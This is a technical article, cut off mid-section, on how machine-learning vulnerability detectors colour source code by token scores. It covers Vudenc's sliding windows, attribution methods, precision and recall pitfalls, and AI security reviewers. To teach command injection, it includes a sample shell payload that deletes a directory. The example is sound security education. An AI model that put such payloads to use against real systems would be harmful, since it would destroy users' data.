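# Per-token confidence highlighting of source code for human security reviewers

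## What a confidence map is and what reviewers want from it

A confidence map colours each token of a program's source code according to how high a trained model scores it for containing a security flaw. A token is the smallest unit of code the model reads, such as a keyword, a name, a bracket or part of a word. Some machine-learning vulnerability detectors produce these maps for security reviewers, who read code to find weaknesses an attacker could use, so that a reviewer with thousands of lines to read can start where the colour is darkest.

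### One flaw, shown two ways

The following Python function makes a small copy of a picture.

```python
def make_thumbnail(filename):
    cmd = "convert " + filename + " -resize 200x200 thumb.png"
    subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True)
```

Suppose the function runs on a photo website and `filename` holds whatever a visitor typed. The function pastes that text into a command line and passes the line to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A name like `cat.jpg` is harmless, but if the visitor types `cat.jpg; rm -rf photos #`, the shell takes the semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another. It then deletes the `photos` directory and ignores everything after the hash sign. Security engineers call this flaw command injection. The usual fix is to remove `shell=True` and pass the program's name and its arguments as a list, so that the visitor's text stays a single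 file name.

A classifier is a trained model that gives a piece of code a score for being vulnerable, here a number between 0 and 1. If it takes the function as a whole, the reviewer gets one line:

```
make_thumbnail: vulnerable (0.91)
```

If it scores every place separately, a display can shade the code. In this sketch, with invented scores, the lightest marks stand for about 0.6, the middle ones for 0.8 and the solid ones for 0.95:

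```
    subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True)
    ░░░░░░░░░░░░░░ ▒▒▒  ██████████
```

A tool colours a place in the code only if its score is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. The choice trades false alarms against missed vulnerabilities. In a program with 10 vulnerable places, a tool with a threshold of 0.5 might colour 20 places, 8 of them vulnerable. Its precision, the share of coloured places that are vulnerable, is then 40%, and its recall, the share of vulnerable places that it colours, is 80%. With a threshold of 0.9, it might colour only 5 places, 4 of them vulnerable. Precision then rises to 80%, but recall falls to 40%, leaving six vulnerable places uncoloured.

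Real tools have the same trade-off. Steenhoek et al. (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, tested DeepVulGuard, their Visual Studio Code extension, on 380 vulnerability examples from open-source Python projects. It reached 80% precision and 32% recall, so about one alert in five was false and the tool missed roughly two flaws in three. These figures depend on what counts as a hit. Steenhoek et al. required the tool to identify the right type of flaw on a line that the later fix changed. Wartschinski et al. (2022), in *VUDENC*, a study of a Python tool that colours tokens by their scores, accepted any overlap between a reported snippet and a known vulnerability. A buyer comparing two tools' precision should first check how each study defined a hit.

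### What the reviewer has to do

A reviewer has to find the flaw, confirm that an attacker could use it, and dismiss false alarms. The bare verdict on `make_thumbnail` helps a little with finding the flaw, because the function has only three lines. With a 300-line function or a whole file, the reviewer would still have nearly all the work to do. Wartschinski and colleagues give two reasons for scoring smaller pieces of code, both from earlier research. Developers often already know which of their files are sensitive, so they learn little from a verdict on a whole file. Two files can also contain nearly the same tokens even though only one is vulnerable.

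Shading narrows the search for vulnerabilities but helps much less with confirming them. `shell=True` is dangerous here only if an outsider can influence `filename`, and a reviewer has to check that in the code that calls the function because the three lines don't show it. If the only caller is a nightly job that passes names from a fixed list, the darkest token on the map marks a bad practice that no outsider can exploit.

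This situation came up often when Steenhoek and colleagues had 17 Microsoft developers run DeepVulGuard on their own projects. The developers commented directly on 51 alerts, all of which had already passed a GPT-4-based filter. They found 18% of the alerts useful and free of significant problems. Another 51% were attributed to missing context, because the tool had wrongly treated a variable as user-controlled or had missed protection elsewhere in the system. The other 31% were harmless patterns that resembled flaws, such as an ordinary constant string mistaken for a password. In one case DeepVulGuard warned that an attacker might redirect users to a malicious site, but the developer knew that the address came from an internal database. DeepVulGuard read one function at a time, and even exact shading of that function could not have shown where the address came from.

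The same interviews give some idea of what people want from the marking. DeepVulGuard underlined exactly the tokens its model picked out, which did not always line up with whole words or expressions. In 58% of the comments on this feature, users complained that the marking looked incomplete. One developer saw an underline start in the middle of a word and wondered whether the tool had the wrong line. Users preferred marks that covered a whole line, variable, string or function call. In another 21% of the comments, users asked for the alert to appear somewhere more useful, such as where the unsafe input enters the program. In `make_thumbnail`, that would be the web form rather than the `subprocess` call.

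DeepVulGuard also showed a confidence score for each alert, and the developers used it mainly to decide what to look at first; 44% of the comments on the score described this. But 39% showed that people were unsure what the number meant. (These are shares of comments, from a small group at one company, and over half of the developers had expertise in building code-analysis tools. Less specialised users would hardly find the number clearer.)

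### Three numbers behind the same colours

Part of the confusion arises because displays of quite different quantities can look identical. The table gives invented but plausible values for pieces of the thumbnail function.

| Piece of code | Classifier's score for this place | Contribution to the verdict on the whole function | Generation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `subprocess.run` | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.70 |
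| `cmd` (last line) | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| `shell` | 0.95 | +0.15 | 0.50 |
| `True` | 0.95 | +0.40 | 0.97 |
| `" -resize 200x200 thumb.png"` | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.0001 |

A confidence map shows the first column of numbers. The classifier scores each token by how vulnerable it looks in its surrounding code. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores because they share most of that code, so `cmd` may be dark partly because of the tokens next to it. A score of 0.95 can be read as a 95% chance of a flaw only if somebody has shown that the scores are calibrated, meaning that they agree with observed frequencies.

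An attribution map shows the second quantity. The classifier scores the whole function once, and a separate calculation estimates how much each token contributed to that score. The simplest method is to hide one token, run the classifier again and record the change. If the function scores 0.91 as written and 0.51 with `True` blanked out, `True` contributed 0.40. Other methods calculate the contribution from the model's internal activity, as Russell and colleagues at the engineering company Draper did for an early heat map in 2018. All these methods measure what moved the verdict, so they produce a result even when the verdict is "not vulnerable". A function that scores 0.04 still has a token that raised the score more than the others did. If the display scales its colours to the strongest token in each function, that harmless token will be as dark as `shell=True` is here.

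A language model is trained to continue text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it, written p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). This is the generation probability, and a display can colour the tokens for which it was low. It measures how predictable a token was, not whether the code is secure. After `subprocess.run(cmd, shell=`, the continuation `True` is close to certain because programmers have written it that way so often, so the dangerous token stays pale. The string with the picture size is harmless, but it turns dark because hardly anyone has written it in exactly that form.

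Older tools that search for unusual code have a similar problem. Wartschinski and colleagues observe that they systematically overlook bugs that are common patterns and raise false alarms over rare but correct code. Low generation probability is a poor substitute for a vulnerability score, but it can still be a reason to check code more closely, particularly code the model itself has just written.

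Readers of a coloured display should therefore find out which of these numbers it shows before asking how accurate it is. The legend may not make this clear, since "confidence" is a natural label for at least two of them.

### Pointing to a place and explaining a verdict

People make two claims about highlighted code, often in the same sentence. The first is that the highlighting shows where the program's flaw is. Researchers check this by comparing the highlighted code with the lines known to be vulnerable, usually those that programmers changed to fix the flaw. This measures the map's location accuracy. The second claim is that the highlighting shows which tokens led the model to its verdict. Known flaws don't help check this, so researchers alter the tokens and see whether the output changes as the map implies, which is a test of faithfulness.

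A map can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a classifier has learned from its training data that variables called `cmd` tend to appear in vulnerable code. An attribution map that highlights `cmd` accurately shows why the classifier flagged the code, but it is a poor guide to the vulnerability, because renaming the variable would lower the score without fixing the code.

Language models' verdicts on whether code is flawed do sometimes depend on names, though the measured effect is modest. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, tested 22 models on more than 2,000 Java test cases, then renamed the variables, methods and classes and tested again. Renaming does not affect whether a flaw is present, yet most of the models did worse. GPT-4o fell from 0.74 to 0.69 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall,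 and GPT-5 fell from 0.87 to 0.84, while o3-mini stayed at 0.86.

Conversely, a confidence map may put its darkest colour on `shell=True` without showing which surrounding tokens produced the score.

Reviewers who ask "why?" often want an account of how the attack would work, which neither kind of map contains. For the thumbnail function, this is the path from the visitor's form through `filename` and `cmd` to the shell. Johnson and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that an effective warning identifies the problem, explains why it matters and describes how to fix it. Prose can do all of this and colour cannot, but prose can also mislead. Their plugin SAFE used GPT-4o to explain the alerts of a conventional scanner, and they noticed that the explanations implied a flaw in the code even when the alert was false, so a clear account of an attack is weak evidence that the attack is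 possible.

### How current AI reviewers report what they find

The automated security reviewers that AI laboratories have released since late 2025 report mostly in prose and try to back their findings with a demonstration. OpenAI announced its agent Aardvark in October 2025 (*Introducing Aardvark*) and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. Before it shows a finding, it tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated environment, a step that OpenAI's *Codex Security* calls validation. The human reviewer then opens a page with a description, reasoning about impact, code excerpts, the validation output and, where available, the path of the data, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security setup*. Google Cloud says its agent CodeMender similarly builds and tests an exploit in the customer's sandbox, and delivers the repair as a code diff. Anthropic's Claude Security rechecks each finding before reporting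 it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a finding includes a severity from low to critical, a file path and line range, the evidence, how the attack works and "Why Claude believes it". People still decide whether to accept a finding, and OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* advises them to look first at the source evidence, severity, confidence, attack paths and coverage.

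Where these products still report confidence, they rate a whole finding. In February, Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) promised a rating for every finding. The hosted product's current list of fields has no separate entry for confidence, but the report from Anthropic's plugin for programmers does. OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin changelog* (2026) records that users have been able to sort findings by highest confidence since June, which is what the Microsoft developers wanted a score for. Neither company lists per-token scores among the parts of a finding. Research tools such as Vudenc still colour code by suspicion, and editor extensions such as DeepVulGuard underline suspect code. Code-hosting sites usually mark whole lines. GitHub shows the line that triggered an alert, and both companies' plugins can export their findings in SARIF,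 a standard format that GitHub's scanning pages accept. Proposed repairs are usually coloured too, but to distinguish added lines from deleted ones.

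## Scoring the code around every token: the Vudenc tool

Vudenc produces a confidence map in the strict sense, because its classifier scores each place in a file separately. Wartschinski and colleagues built it for Python, when most research on learned vulnerability detection dealt with C, C++ and Java. The tool treats code as plain text. A window moves through the file in small steps, a neural network scores the text inside the window, and Vudenc colours the code in the middle of the window according to that score. How closely the colouring matches the vulnerable code depends largely on how the training examples were labelled.

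### Learning from security fixes

A network of this kind needs thousands of examples with the vulnerable code already marked. Marking them by hand would have taken too long, so Wartschinski and colleagues inferred the marks from commits on GitHub. A commit is a saved change to a program, and it records the old code, the new code and a short message. If the message mentions fixing an SQL injection, the code the commit changed or deleted was probably the vulnerable part.

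Their search returned 25,040 such commits from 14,686 projects. They threw out commits that changed the code in too many places, because those tend to mix a fix with other work. They also dropped duplicates, files longer than 10,000 characters and projects that exist to demonstrate attacks. That left 1,009 commits, covering seven types of flaw.

Vudenc labels code as vulnerable if a fix changed or deleted it. It labels the rest of the old file, and all of the new version, as "(probably) not vulnerable". The usual fix for `make_thumbnail` from the previous section would replace its second and third lines, so both would be labelled vulnerable in full, including the harmless picture size.

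Bagheri and Hegedűs (2024), in *Towards a Block-Level ML-Based Python Vulnerability Detection Tool*, describe almost the same procedure and are unusually open about its problems. Searches for "brute force" often found programs that solve a problem by trying every possibility, with no attacker involved. Some commits were described as fixes for remote code execution but also changed eight other files, and only a human reader could have told which changes concerned the flaw.

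They also report two datasets that failed. The first contained only the snippets around each fix, with equal numbers from before and after. The classifier learned to tell the two apart, but on whole files it raised an "astonishing number of false positives", because nearly all the code in a real file is clean. For the second, they cut out the vulnerable blocks at whatever length the fix happened to have, then chopped the remaining code into equal pieces. Because a block's length now revealed its label, precision and recall were very high, but the classifier did badly on new files. In both cases a good score on snippets was a poor guide to how the map would look on a real program. The remedy, which Vudenc uses too, is to cut up the whole file by one rule and attach the labels afterwards.

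### From tokens to a score

Vudenc first removes the comments and splits the code into tokens with Python's own tokenizer, which turns `def my_function():` into five tokens. It then uses word2vec to convert each token into a list of 200 numbers, so that tokens used in similar surroundings get similar lists. Wartschinski and colleagues trained word2vec on 69.5 million tokens of Python code from GitHub.

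Vudenc assigns numbers only to tokens that occur at least ten times in that collection and skips the rest. Names and strings peculiar to one program, such as `make_thumbnail` or the string with the picture size, therefore probably never reach the classifier. They still get a colour on the map, but it comes entirely from the code around them.

The classifier is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes the tokens in order and carries an internal state along, so that an early token can still affect the result at the end. Its output is a single score. The authors trained a separate network for each type of flaw, so every place in a file has seven scores, and a reviewer who wants to check for everything needs seven maps or a rule for merging them. A single network for all types may be less accurate. Jandieri, in *Optimizing Vulnerability Detection with Natural Language Processing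 Techniques*, a bachelor's thesis on Vudenc's data, replaced the LSTM with a transformer, the newer design behind today's language models. Seven separate transformers reached an average F1 score of 96%, while one transformer for all seven types reached 82%. (A variant that pooled the data before dividing it into training and test parts got 93%.)

The sliding window connects these scores to places in the code. It has a small focus, which Vudenc is about to colour, and a context of about 200 characters around it. The network scores the whole context, and Vudenc assigns that score to the focus. The focus then moves 5 characters and the network runs again. Both focus and context begin and end at token boundaries. At the start of a file, most of the context lies after the focus. Lines in the dataset average about 48 characters, so the context covers roughly two lines on either side of the focus.

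Vudenc gives each band of scores its own colour, with red for code it flags as possibly vulnerable. The published example is a command injection in code much like the thumbnail function, from a program where a user really could influence the command.

### Why the colour spreads

For training, Vudenc labels a 200-character block vulnerable if any part of it overlaps the code that the fix changed, and this rule determines much of what the map looks like.

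Take the call `os.system(user_text)`, which is 20 characters long, and suppose it is the whole flaw. When the focus is 90 characters before the call, the context still includes the call, so the block gets the label "vulnerable" even if the code at the focus is harmless. This holds for about 100 characters on each side. The flaw therefore marks 100 + 20 + 100 = 220 characters, or 44 focus positions, of which only 4 lie on the flaw itself. In the following sketch, each block stands for one focus position:

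```
flaw                        ████
labelled    ▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒████▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒
```

A classifier that reproduced Vudenc's labels perfectly would colour eleven times too much code, but it would still score 100% precision and recall in Vudenc's test because the test snippets follow the same labelling rule.

For a flaw of L characters and a context of m characters, the excess is (L + m) / L, or 1 + m/L. With Vudenc's context of 200, it comes to about five for a flaw that fills one average line and to two for a flaw of 200 characters. (Token boundaries shift the exact counts a little.)

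A coloured patch of about five lines is useful to a reviewer searching a 300-line file. But most of the coloured tokens have nothing to do with the flaw, so a reviewer who treats every one as suspect will be misled.

A real map may be less uniform than the sketch. Near the edge of the coloured stretch, the context may include only a fragment of the flaw, and the network may give a lower score there. The colour would then fade outwards from a dark centre, and a higher threshold would shorten the coloured stretch. But training does not encourage this fading, because contexts at the edge and in the middle have the same label. Wartschinski and colleagues show examples of coloured code but do not measure how closely the colour fits the changed lines. Even a well-placed dark spot would show only the network's score for the whole context, not the reason for that score.

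#### Why a longer context still scored better

In tests of context lengths from 30 to 200 characters, the F1 score improved as the context grew and as the steps got smaller. A shorter context might limit the spread, but it lowered the F1 score.

They offer two explanations. A longer context gives the network more information about how a token is used, and whether a token is dangerous usually depends on its use. It also makes neighbouring blocks overlap more, so the same flaw appears at different positions in many training examples, which may help the network learn which part of the block matters. They stopped at 200 because longer blocks exceeded the capacity of their machines, so 200 may not be the best length.

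The Vudenc paper acknowledges that a prediction "might get a little less accurate" when the flaw is elsewhere in the block. This understates the loss of accuracy for short flaws.

This result also calls for caution because changing the length of the context changes the task. With 30 characters of context, the call to `os.system` marks only 50 characters, and a network has to place the flaw within that stretch to score well. With 200 characters of context, it can place the flaw anywhere within 220. Some of the improvement in F1 is real, because the network has more context to use, and some comes from the easier target, but the published figures don't show how much comes from each.

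Jandieri tested a wider range and found the same pattern. The F1 score rose from about 52% with a window of 10 characters to about 96% with 500, and doubling the window again added only 0.3 points. Jandieri also noticed that with a window of 1,000 characters and steps of 10, a single vulnerable 10-character token would mark up to 100 blocks in a row. In the thesis, Jandieri settled on 250 characters as a compromise and conceded that a block can contain over fifty tokens, with no indication of which ones cause the problem.

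Jandieri suggests combining two networks, one with a long window to find the suspicious region and one with a short window to locate the flaw within it. Another option would be to keep the long context as input but label each block by its focus alone. A perfect classifier would then colour 4 positions for the `os.system` call instead of 44. However, this would leave only one vulnerable example to learn from for every eleven that Vudenc has now, and such examples are already scarce.

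### What the precision and recall figures count

The table gives the results that Wartschinski and colleagues report for each type of flaw, with the number of fixes behind them.

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Fixes | Vulnerable share of snippets | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Alter a database query | 406 | 19.2% | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in other visitors' browsers | 69 | 8.7% | 91.9% | 80.8% |
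| Command injection | Run system commands on the server | 106 | 12.2% | 94.0% | 87.2% |
| Cross-site request forgery | Make a user's browser send an unintended request | 141 | 13.1% | 92.9% | 85.4% |
| Remote code execution | Run program code on the server | 54 | 9.0% | 96.0% | 82.2% |
| Path disclosure | Reach files outside the permitted directory | 140 | 11.8% | 92.0% | 84.4% |
| Open redirect | Send a trusted site's visitors to a malicious one | 93 | 13.3% | 91.0% | 83.9% |

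(The paper also gives two snippet counts per type, under the headings "training" and "test". In every row the vulnerable share equals the second count divided by the first, so the second is probably the number of vulnerable snippets. The shares themselves fit the reported accuracy.)

SQL injection has by far the most training data and the worst results, even though Vudenc's settings were tuned on it. Remote code execution has the fewest fixes and the highest precision. One possible explanation is that the 406 SQL injection fixes, from 336 projects, vary more than the 54 remote code execution fixes, from 50 projects, which would make the smaller test easier. If so, the best figures in the table are the least likely to hold up on unfamiliar code.

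All these figures count snippets, and a snippet counts as vulnerable if it overlaps a flaw at all, so a recall of 80% doesn't mean that Vudenc found 80% of the flaws. Suppose a test contains one flaw of 800 characters and four flaws of 20. The long flaw produces (800 + 200) / 5 = 200 vulnerable snippets, and the short ones produce 44 each, or 176 in total. A network that recognised only the long flaw would find one flaw in five but have a recall of 200 / 376, or about 53%. Recall can also understate the share of flaws found. A network that coloured only the 4 positions on each short flaw would find all four flaws but have a recall of 9% on them.

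The test snippets may also have closely resembled the training snippets. The authors tested each network on snippets that it had not processed in training, but they don't say whether snippets from one file could be in both the training and test sets. Two neighbouring snippets can share 195 of their 200 characters. Bagheri and Hegedűs chose 70% of their data at random for training. If they drew individual snippets, the chance that at least one of a test snippet's two direct neighbours was in the training data is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. A network could then do well by memorising the neighbour.

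Jandieri's experiments with the step length fit this suspicion. The F1 score was 75% with steps of 100 characters and 98.5% with steps of one character, which make consecutive snippets nearly identical. Smaller steps also produce more training data, so memorising may not be the whole explanation. Separating the files would not fully solve the problem. Wartschinski and colleagues removed duplicate projects but warn that open-source projects copy code from one another, so parts of different repositories may be near-duplicates. A buyer should ask for results on projects that contributed nothing to the training data.

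Training the same network twice can shift the results by a few percentage points, and most configurations were trained only once because a run took between one and ten hours, so small differences between vulnerability types in the table mean little. Vulnerable snippets made up 9% to 19% of the data, far more than in ordinary code, so precision would be lower in daily use.

### Flaws that the labels miss

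Labels taken from fixes are reliable only if the fixes worked. Wartschinski and colleagues checked some of them and found commits that did not solve the problem, code with several flaws at once, and fixes that introduced a new flaw. They had no automatic way to catch such cases and relied on the much larger number of sound fixes to outweigh them. That is reasonable for training, where a network can average over some noise, but less reassuring for testing, because the same errors affect the labels used to score the network.

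Unpatched flaws are harder to deal with because the code containing them is labeled clean, whether programmers overlooked the weakness or knew about it and didn't care. A network trained on such labels learns not to highlight similar code. If it does flag a real but unpatched flaw, the test records a false positive. The authors accept this limitation and see some benefit in it, since problems that programmers bothered to fix are more likely to be genuine.

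Many flaws also depend on code in different places, and according to the Vudenc paper, the model cannot learn such connections when the lines are far apart or in different files. This is a serious restriction because the model has only about four lines of context. In the thumbnail function, Vudenc could recognise the risky call but could not determine whether an attacker controls the text that reaches it.

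A related problem arises when the flaw is a missing piece of code. Websites usually prevent cross-site request forgery by checking a secret value sent with each request, and a programmer who forgot the check fixes the flaw by adding it. Bagheri and Hegedűs observe that such a commit may not change or remove any existing vulnerable code, and that the new lines could often go in several places. In their example of request forgery, a function doesn't check the security cookie. A confidence map can only colour tokens that exist, so the colour has to fall on code near the gap, and a reviewer who inspects that code may find nothing wrong with it.

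Wartschinski and colleagues did not test Vudenc with reviewers. They name understandability and actionability as the main tasks for future work, meaning whether people can make sense of the results and act on them. Their figures measure only how well the networks classify snippets, so it remains an assumption that the coloured display helps anyone review code.

### Later tools and classifiers

Bagheri and Hegedűs wanted to turn this method into something developers could use. They kept the small focus and the sliding context, and put their trained networks into a simple text editor called VulDetective. It shows comments in grey, vulnerable code in red and the rest in green. Green is a questionable choice because most people read it as "safe", while Bagheri and Hegedűs say their negative label should make the much weaker claim "at least not demonstrated to be vulnerable". Leaving such code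 uncoloured would be closer to that meaning.

Their results should not be counted as independent evidence for Vudenc. The best version replaces word2vec with BERT, a language model that represents each token in its context, and reaches an average precision of 91.4% and recall of 83.2%. But its precision, recall and F1 scores for the six types of flaw match Vudenc's published figures to the decimal in 17 of 18 cases. This is hard to explain, because the paper describes a different way of representing code and a larger dataset, with 582 fixes for SQL injection where Vudenc had 406. They also say that retraining the same model shifts its scores by 1 to 3%.

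Yang, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vulnerability Detection Using Deep Learning Technique*, made a similar change for SQL injection only. They used CodeBERT, a language model trained on both code and ordinary text, and report 86.2% precision and 80.0% recall, compared with 82.2% and 78.0% for Vudenc's design. They say they retrained Vudenc's design on their own data, but the figures they give for it are again identical to the published ones, so the small advantage may come partly from a difference in data.

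A later comparison got the opposite result. In *Optimizing Code Embeddings and ML Classifiers for Python Source Code Vulnerability Detection*, Farasat and Posegga (2025) reused Vudenc's data with an LSTM that processes the code in both directions. With word2vec it reached 96.8% precision and 93.8% recall on SQL injection, but with CodeBERT only 66.2% and 46.7%. Across all seven vulnerability types, the word2vec version averaged 96.2% precision and 93.3% recall. When they used a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, the best results came from GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that takes account of how data moves through a program. The best representation evidently depends on the network it is used with, and a newer language model does not always give better results.

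These gains don't show that the colour marks flaws more exactly. Farasat and Posegga describe labels that cover the surrounding code as well as the changed code, and Jandieri labels a whole window by whether it contains any part of the fix. A classifier that matches such labels more closely will also mark the code around a flaw more reliably. Jandieri's transformers raised the F1 score from 87% to 96%, but this could give a reviewer a more complete patch of colour and no better idea of which token to look at.

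Some newer classifiers use more than the plain text of the code. *Application of Advanced AI Methods for Precise Vulnerability Detection* (Bagheri, 2025) combines an LSTM with two newer kinds of network, one of them a language model for code, and adds graphs of the program's syntax, control flow and data flow, but it still classifies blocks. Data-flow information could help detect flaws that depend on where a value comes from, if the graph extends beyond the block.

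Other tools flag whole lines. AIBugHunter, a Visual Studio Code extension first released in November 2022, predicts which lines are vulnerable, what type of flaw they contain and how severe it is, and suggests a repair. Flagging whole lines is less ambitious than flagging tokens, but closer to what DeepVulGuard's users asked for.

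## Deriving a map from a verdict on a whole function

Most learned vulnerability detectors return a single score for a whole function, so a map based on that score has to be an attribution map. Several methods can calculate one, and they can colour the same function quite differently.

Unlike Vudenc's approach, this one needs training labels only for functions rather than individual lines, and its classifier can use far more than four lines of context. The drawback is that the training doesn't teach the classifier to locate vulnerable code within a function.

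### The red overlay in the Draper demonstration

An early example is *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning* (Russell, Kim and colleagues, 2018). The team collected over 12 million C and C++ functions and kept about 1.3 million after strictly removing duplicates. Most had no labels, so the team ran three static analysers, which check code against fixed rules. They counted a function as vulnerable if an analyser reported a kind of problem that the team's security researchers considered dangerous.

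The system reduces all code to a vocabulary of 156 tokens. Keywords and operators keep their own tokens, but every variable name becomes the same placeholder. The overlay therefore can't highlight a variable because it has a suspicious name such as `cmd`. But `if (n < size)` and `if (m < size)` also become identical, so the classifier can't detect that a programmer checked the wrong variable.

The network turns each token into 13 numbers and slides 512 filters along the sequence. Each filter covers nine tokens at a time and responds strongly to a pattern it has learned. The network keeps only each filter's highest response, so a function of any length yields 512 numbers, which two small layers turn into a score.

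A screenshot of the team's interactive demonstration shows a function with red shading over the suspicious code. Russell and colleagues call this a convolutional feature activation map and cite a method for images, class activation mapping. In that method, the colour at position i is a weighted sum of the filter responses there:

M(i) = w₁f₁(i) + w₂f₂(i) + … + wₖfₖ(i)

Here f₁(i) is the response of the first filter at position i, and w₁ is that filter's weight in the score for "vulnerable". Suppose two filters have weights 2 and −1. At a call to `memcpy`, which copies memory, they respond with 0.8 and 0.1, so the colour value is 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. At a length check they respond with 0.1 and 0.9, which gives 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7.

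In the original design, the network averages each filter's responses over all positions and multiplies the averages by the weights. The raw score is then the average of M(i) plus a constant, so the map divides up the score exactly. This isn't true of Draper's network, for two reasons. First, it takes each filter's maximum instead of the average. If a filter responds with 0.9 to one `memcpy` call and 0.8 to another, deleting the second call would not change the filter's output, but the map would still colour both calls almost equally. Second, two more layers follow, so no filter has a single fixed weight. Russell and colleagues don't give the formula they used instead.

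There is a more basic problem. On real code, their best classifier was not this network but a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote. The forest took the network's 512 numbers as input and reached an F1 score of 0.566, against 0.540 for the network alone. (On synthetic test programs the order was reversed, with 0.824 for the forest and 0.840 for the network.)

The overlay can show what the filters responded to, which matters to both the network's classifier and the forest, and perhaps how the network weighted those responses. It can't show how the forest used them, because a forest has no filter weights. Its trees apply rules such as "filter 37 above 0.6", which a weighted sum can't represent. Where the two classifiers disagree, the overlay may therefore explain the network's verdict, while the tool reports the forest's.

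Russell and colleagues concede that static analysers locate flaws better, but say that such visualisations "help understand why our algorithms make their decisions". This overstates how well the visualisations explain their best classifier's decisions. A buyer should also ask whether the map explains the final verdict in any tool that passes one model's output to another, as DeepVulGuard does with its GPT-4-based filter.

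### Masking tokens and averaging the results

The first section's method of hiding one token at a time, called masking, avoids this difficulty because it needs nothing but the final score, whatever produced it. With F for that score, the formula is

contribution of token i = F(all tokens) − F(all tokens except i)

The next table extends the thumbnail example to a second token, the `filename` that the function inserts into the command. The scores are also invented.

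| `filename` | `True` | Score of the function |
|---|---|---|
| masked | masked | 0.11 |
| masked | present | 0.31 |
| present | masked | 0.51 |
| present | present | 0.91 |

`True` contributes 0.40, as before. Masking `filename` lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.31, so it contributes 0.60. These contributions add up to 1.00, but the two tokens together raise the score by only 0.80, from 0.11 to 0.91. The method counts 0.20 twice because that part of the score depends on both tokens being present, so masking either one removes it.

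The opposite error, leaving a real flaw unmarked, is worse for a reviewer. Suppose a function contains two separate command injections, and either one is enough for a score of 0.90. Hiding either one leaves the score at 0.90 because the other is still there, so both get a contribution of zero and the map stays blank.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve both problems by averaging. Starting with everything masked, the method reveals the tokens one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each token's changes. In the thumbnail example there are two orders. `True` adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. `filename` adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its value is 0.50. The two values now sum to 0.80, the full change in score. In the function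 with two injections, if the score with both hidden is 0.10, each flaw gets (0.80 + 0) / 2 = 0.40.

For n tokens, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S and i) − F(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of tokens that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Real code has too many sets of tokens for an exact calculation. A function with n tokens has 2ⁿ sets, which is about a million for 20 tokens and a number with 151 digits for 500. Tools therefore sample some of the orders or use an approximation. One such approximation, DeepLiftSHAP, compares the network's internal activity on the code with its activity on reference inputs.

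*Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (Islam, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for junior developers that uses DeepLiftSHAP. A separately trained part of the model predicts the first and last line of the vulnerable code. The tool then adds up the token contributions in each line and presents the highest-scoring line before that range as the "root cause". In the thumbnail function, the tool might mark the `subprocess` call as the vulnerable line and the line that builds `cmd` as its cause. That would be useful to a reviewer, but the calculation doesn't establish that the line caused the vulnerability, because a Shapley value measures influence on the model's score, not on what the program does.

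All methods that hide tokens also have to put something in their place. `shell=` with nothing after it is not valid Python, and a classifier that has only seen working code may react to the broken syntax as well as to the missing token. Many models also split rare names into pieces, and hiding one piece of a long name may have little effect on the verdict because the model can still recognise the name from the rest.

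### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. It takes little compute to calculate in a neural network, but it can be misleading. Once a score is close to 1, even a decisive token may have a gradient near zero because the score has little room left to rise.

Integrated gradients get round this by following the score all the way up from a neutral starting point, the baseline. For code, the baseline is often a sequence of padding tokens, the filler that brings short inputs to a standard length. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient along the way. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, give the formula as

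IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

The thumbnail example shows how this works. Let a stand for `True` and b for `filename`, with 0 for masked and 1 for present. The following function reproduces all four scores in the table:

F(a, b) = 0.11 + 0.20a + 0.40b + 0.20ab

The gradient for `True` is 0.20 + 0.20b. On the straight path, a and b both equal α, so the gradient becomes 0.20 + 0.20α, which rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and averages 0.30. The gradient for `filename` is 0.40 + 0.20a, which averages 0.50. These averages equal the Shapley values because the function is so simple. In a real network, the two methods usually give different values.

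The contributions again sum to 0.80. This is a general property of integrated gradients:

sum of all contributions = F(x) − F(x′)

At each point on the path, the gradients multiplied by the distances (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) add up to the rate at which the score is changing. Integrating that rate from start to finish gives the total change, so the contributions sum to the change in score. A computer approximates the integral with a limited number of steps, so a developer can use this property as a test. If the contributions don't sum to the change in score, the calculation needs more steps.

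Passing this test doesn't show that the baseline was a good choice. If a sequence of padding scores 0.30 instead of 0.11, there is only 0.61 to distribute, and the individual contributions may change as well. The path also goes through inputs that no program could contain. The network receives each token as a list of numbers, 768 in CodeBERT, and a list halfway between those for padding and `True` doesn't represent any token. The method also doesn't work on Draper's random forest, because the forest's output changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

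### Attention and LineVul

The best-known tool of this kind takes its map from inside the classifier. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, trained CodeBERT to classify C and C++ functions as vulnerable or not. CodeBERT is a transformer, a network in which every token draws information from all the others. Attention weights determine how much it draws from each:

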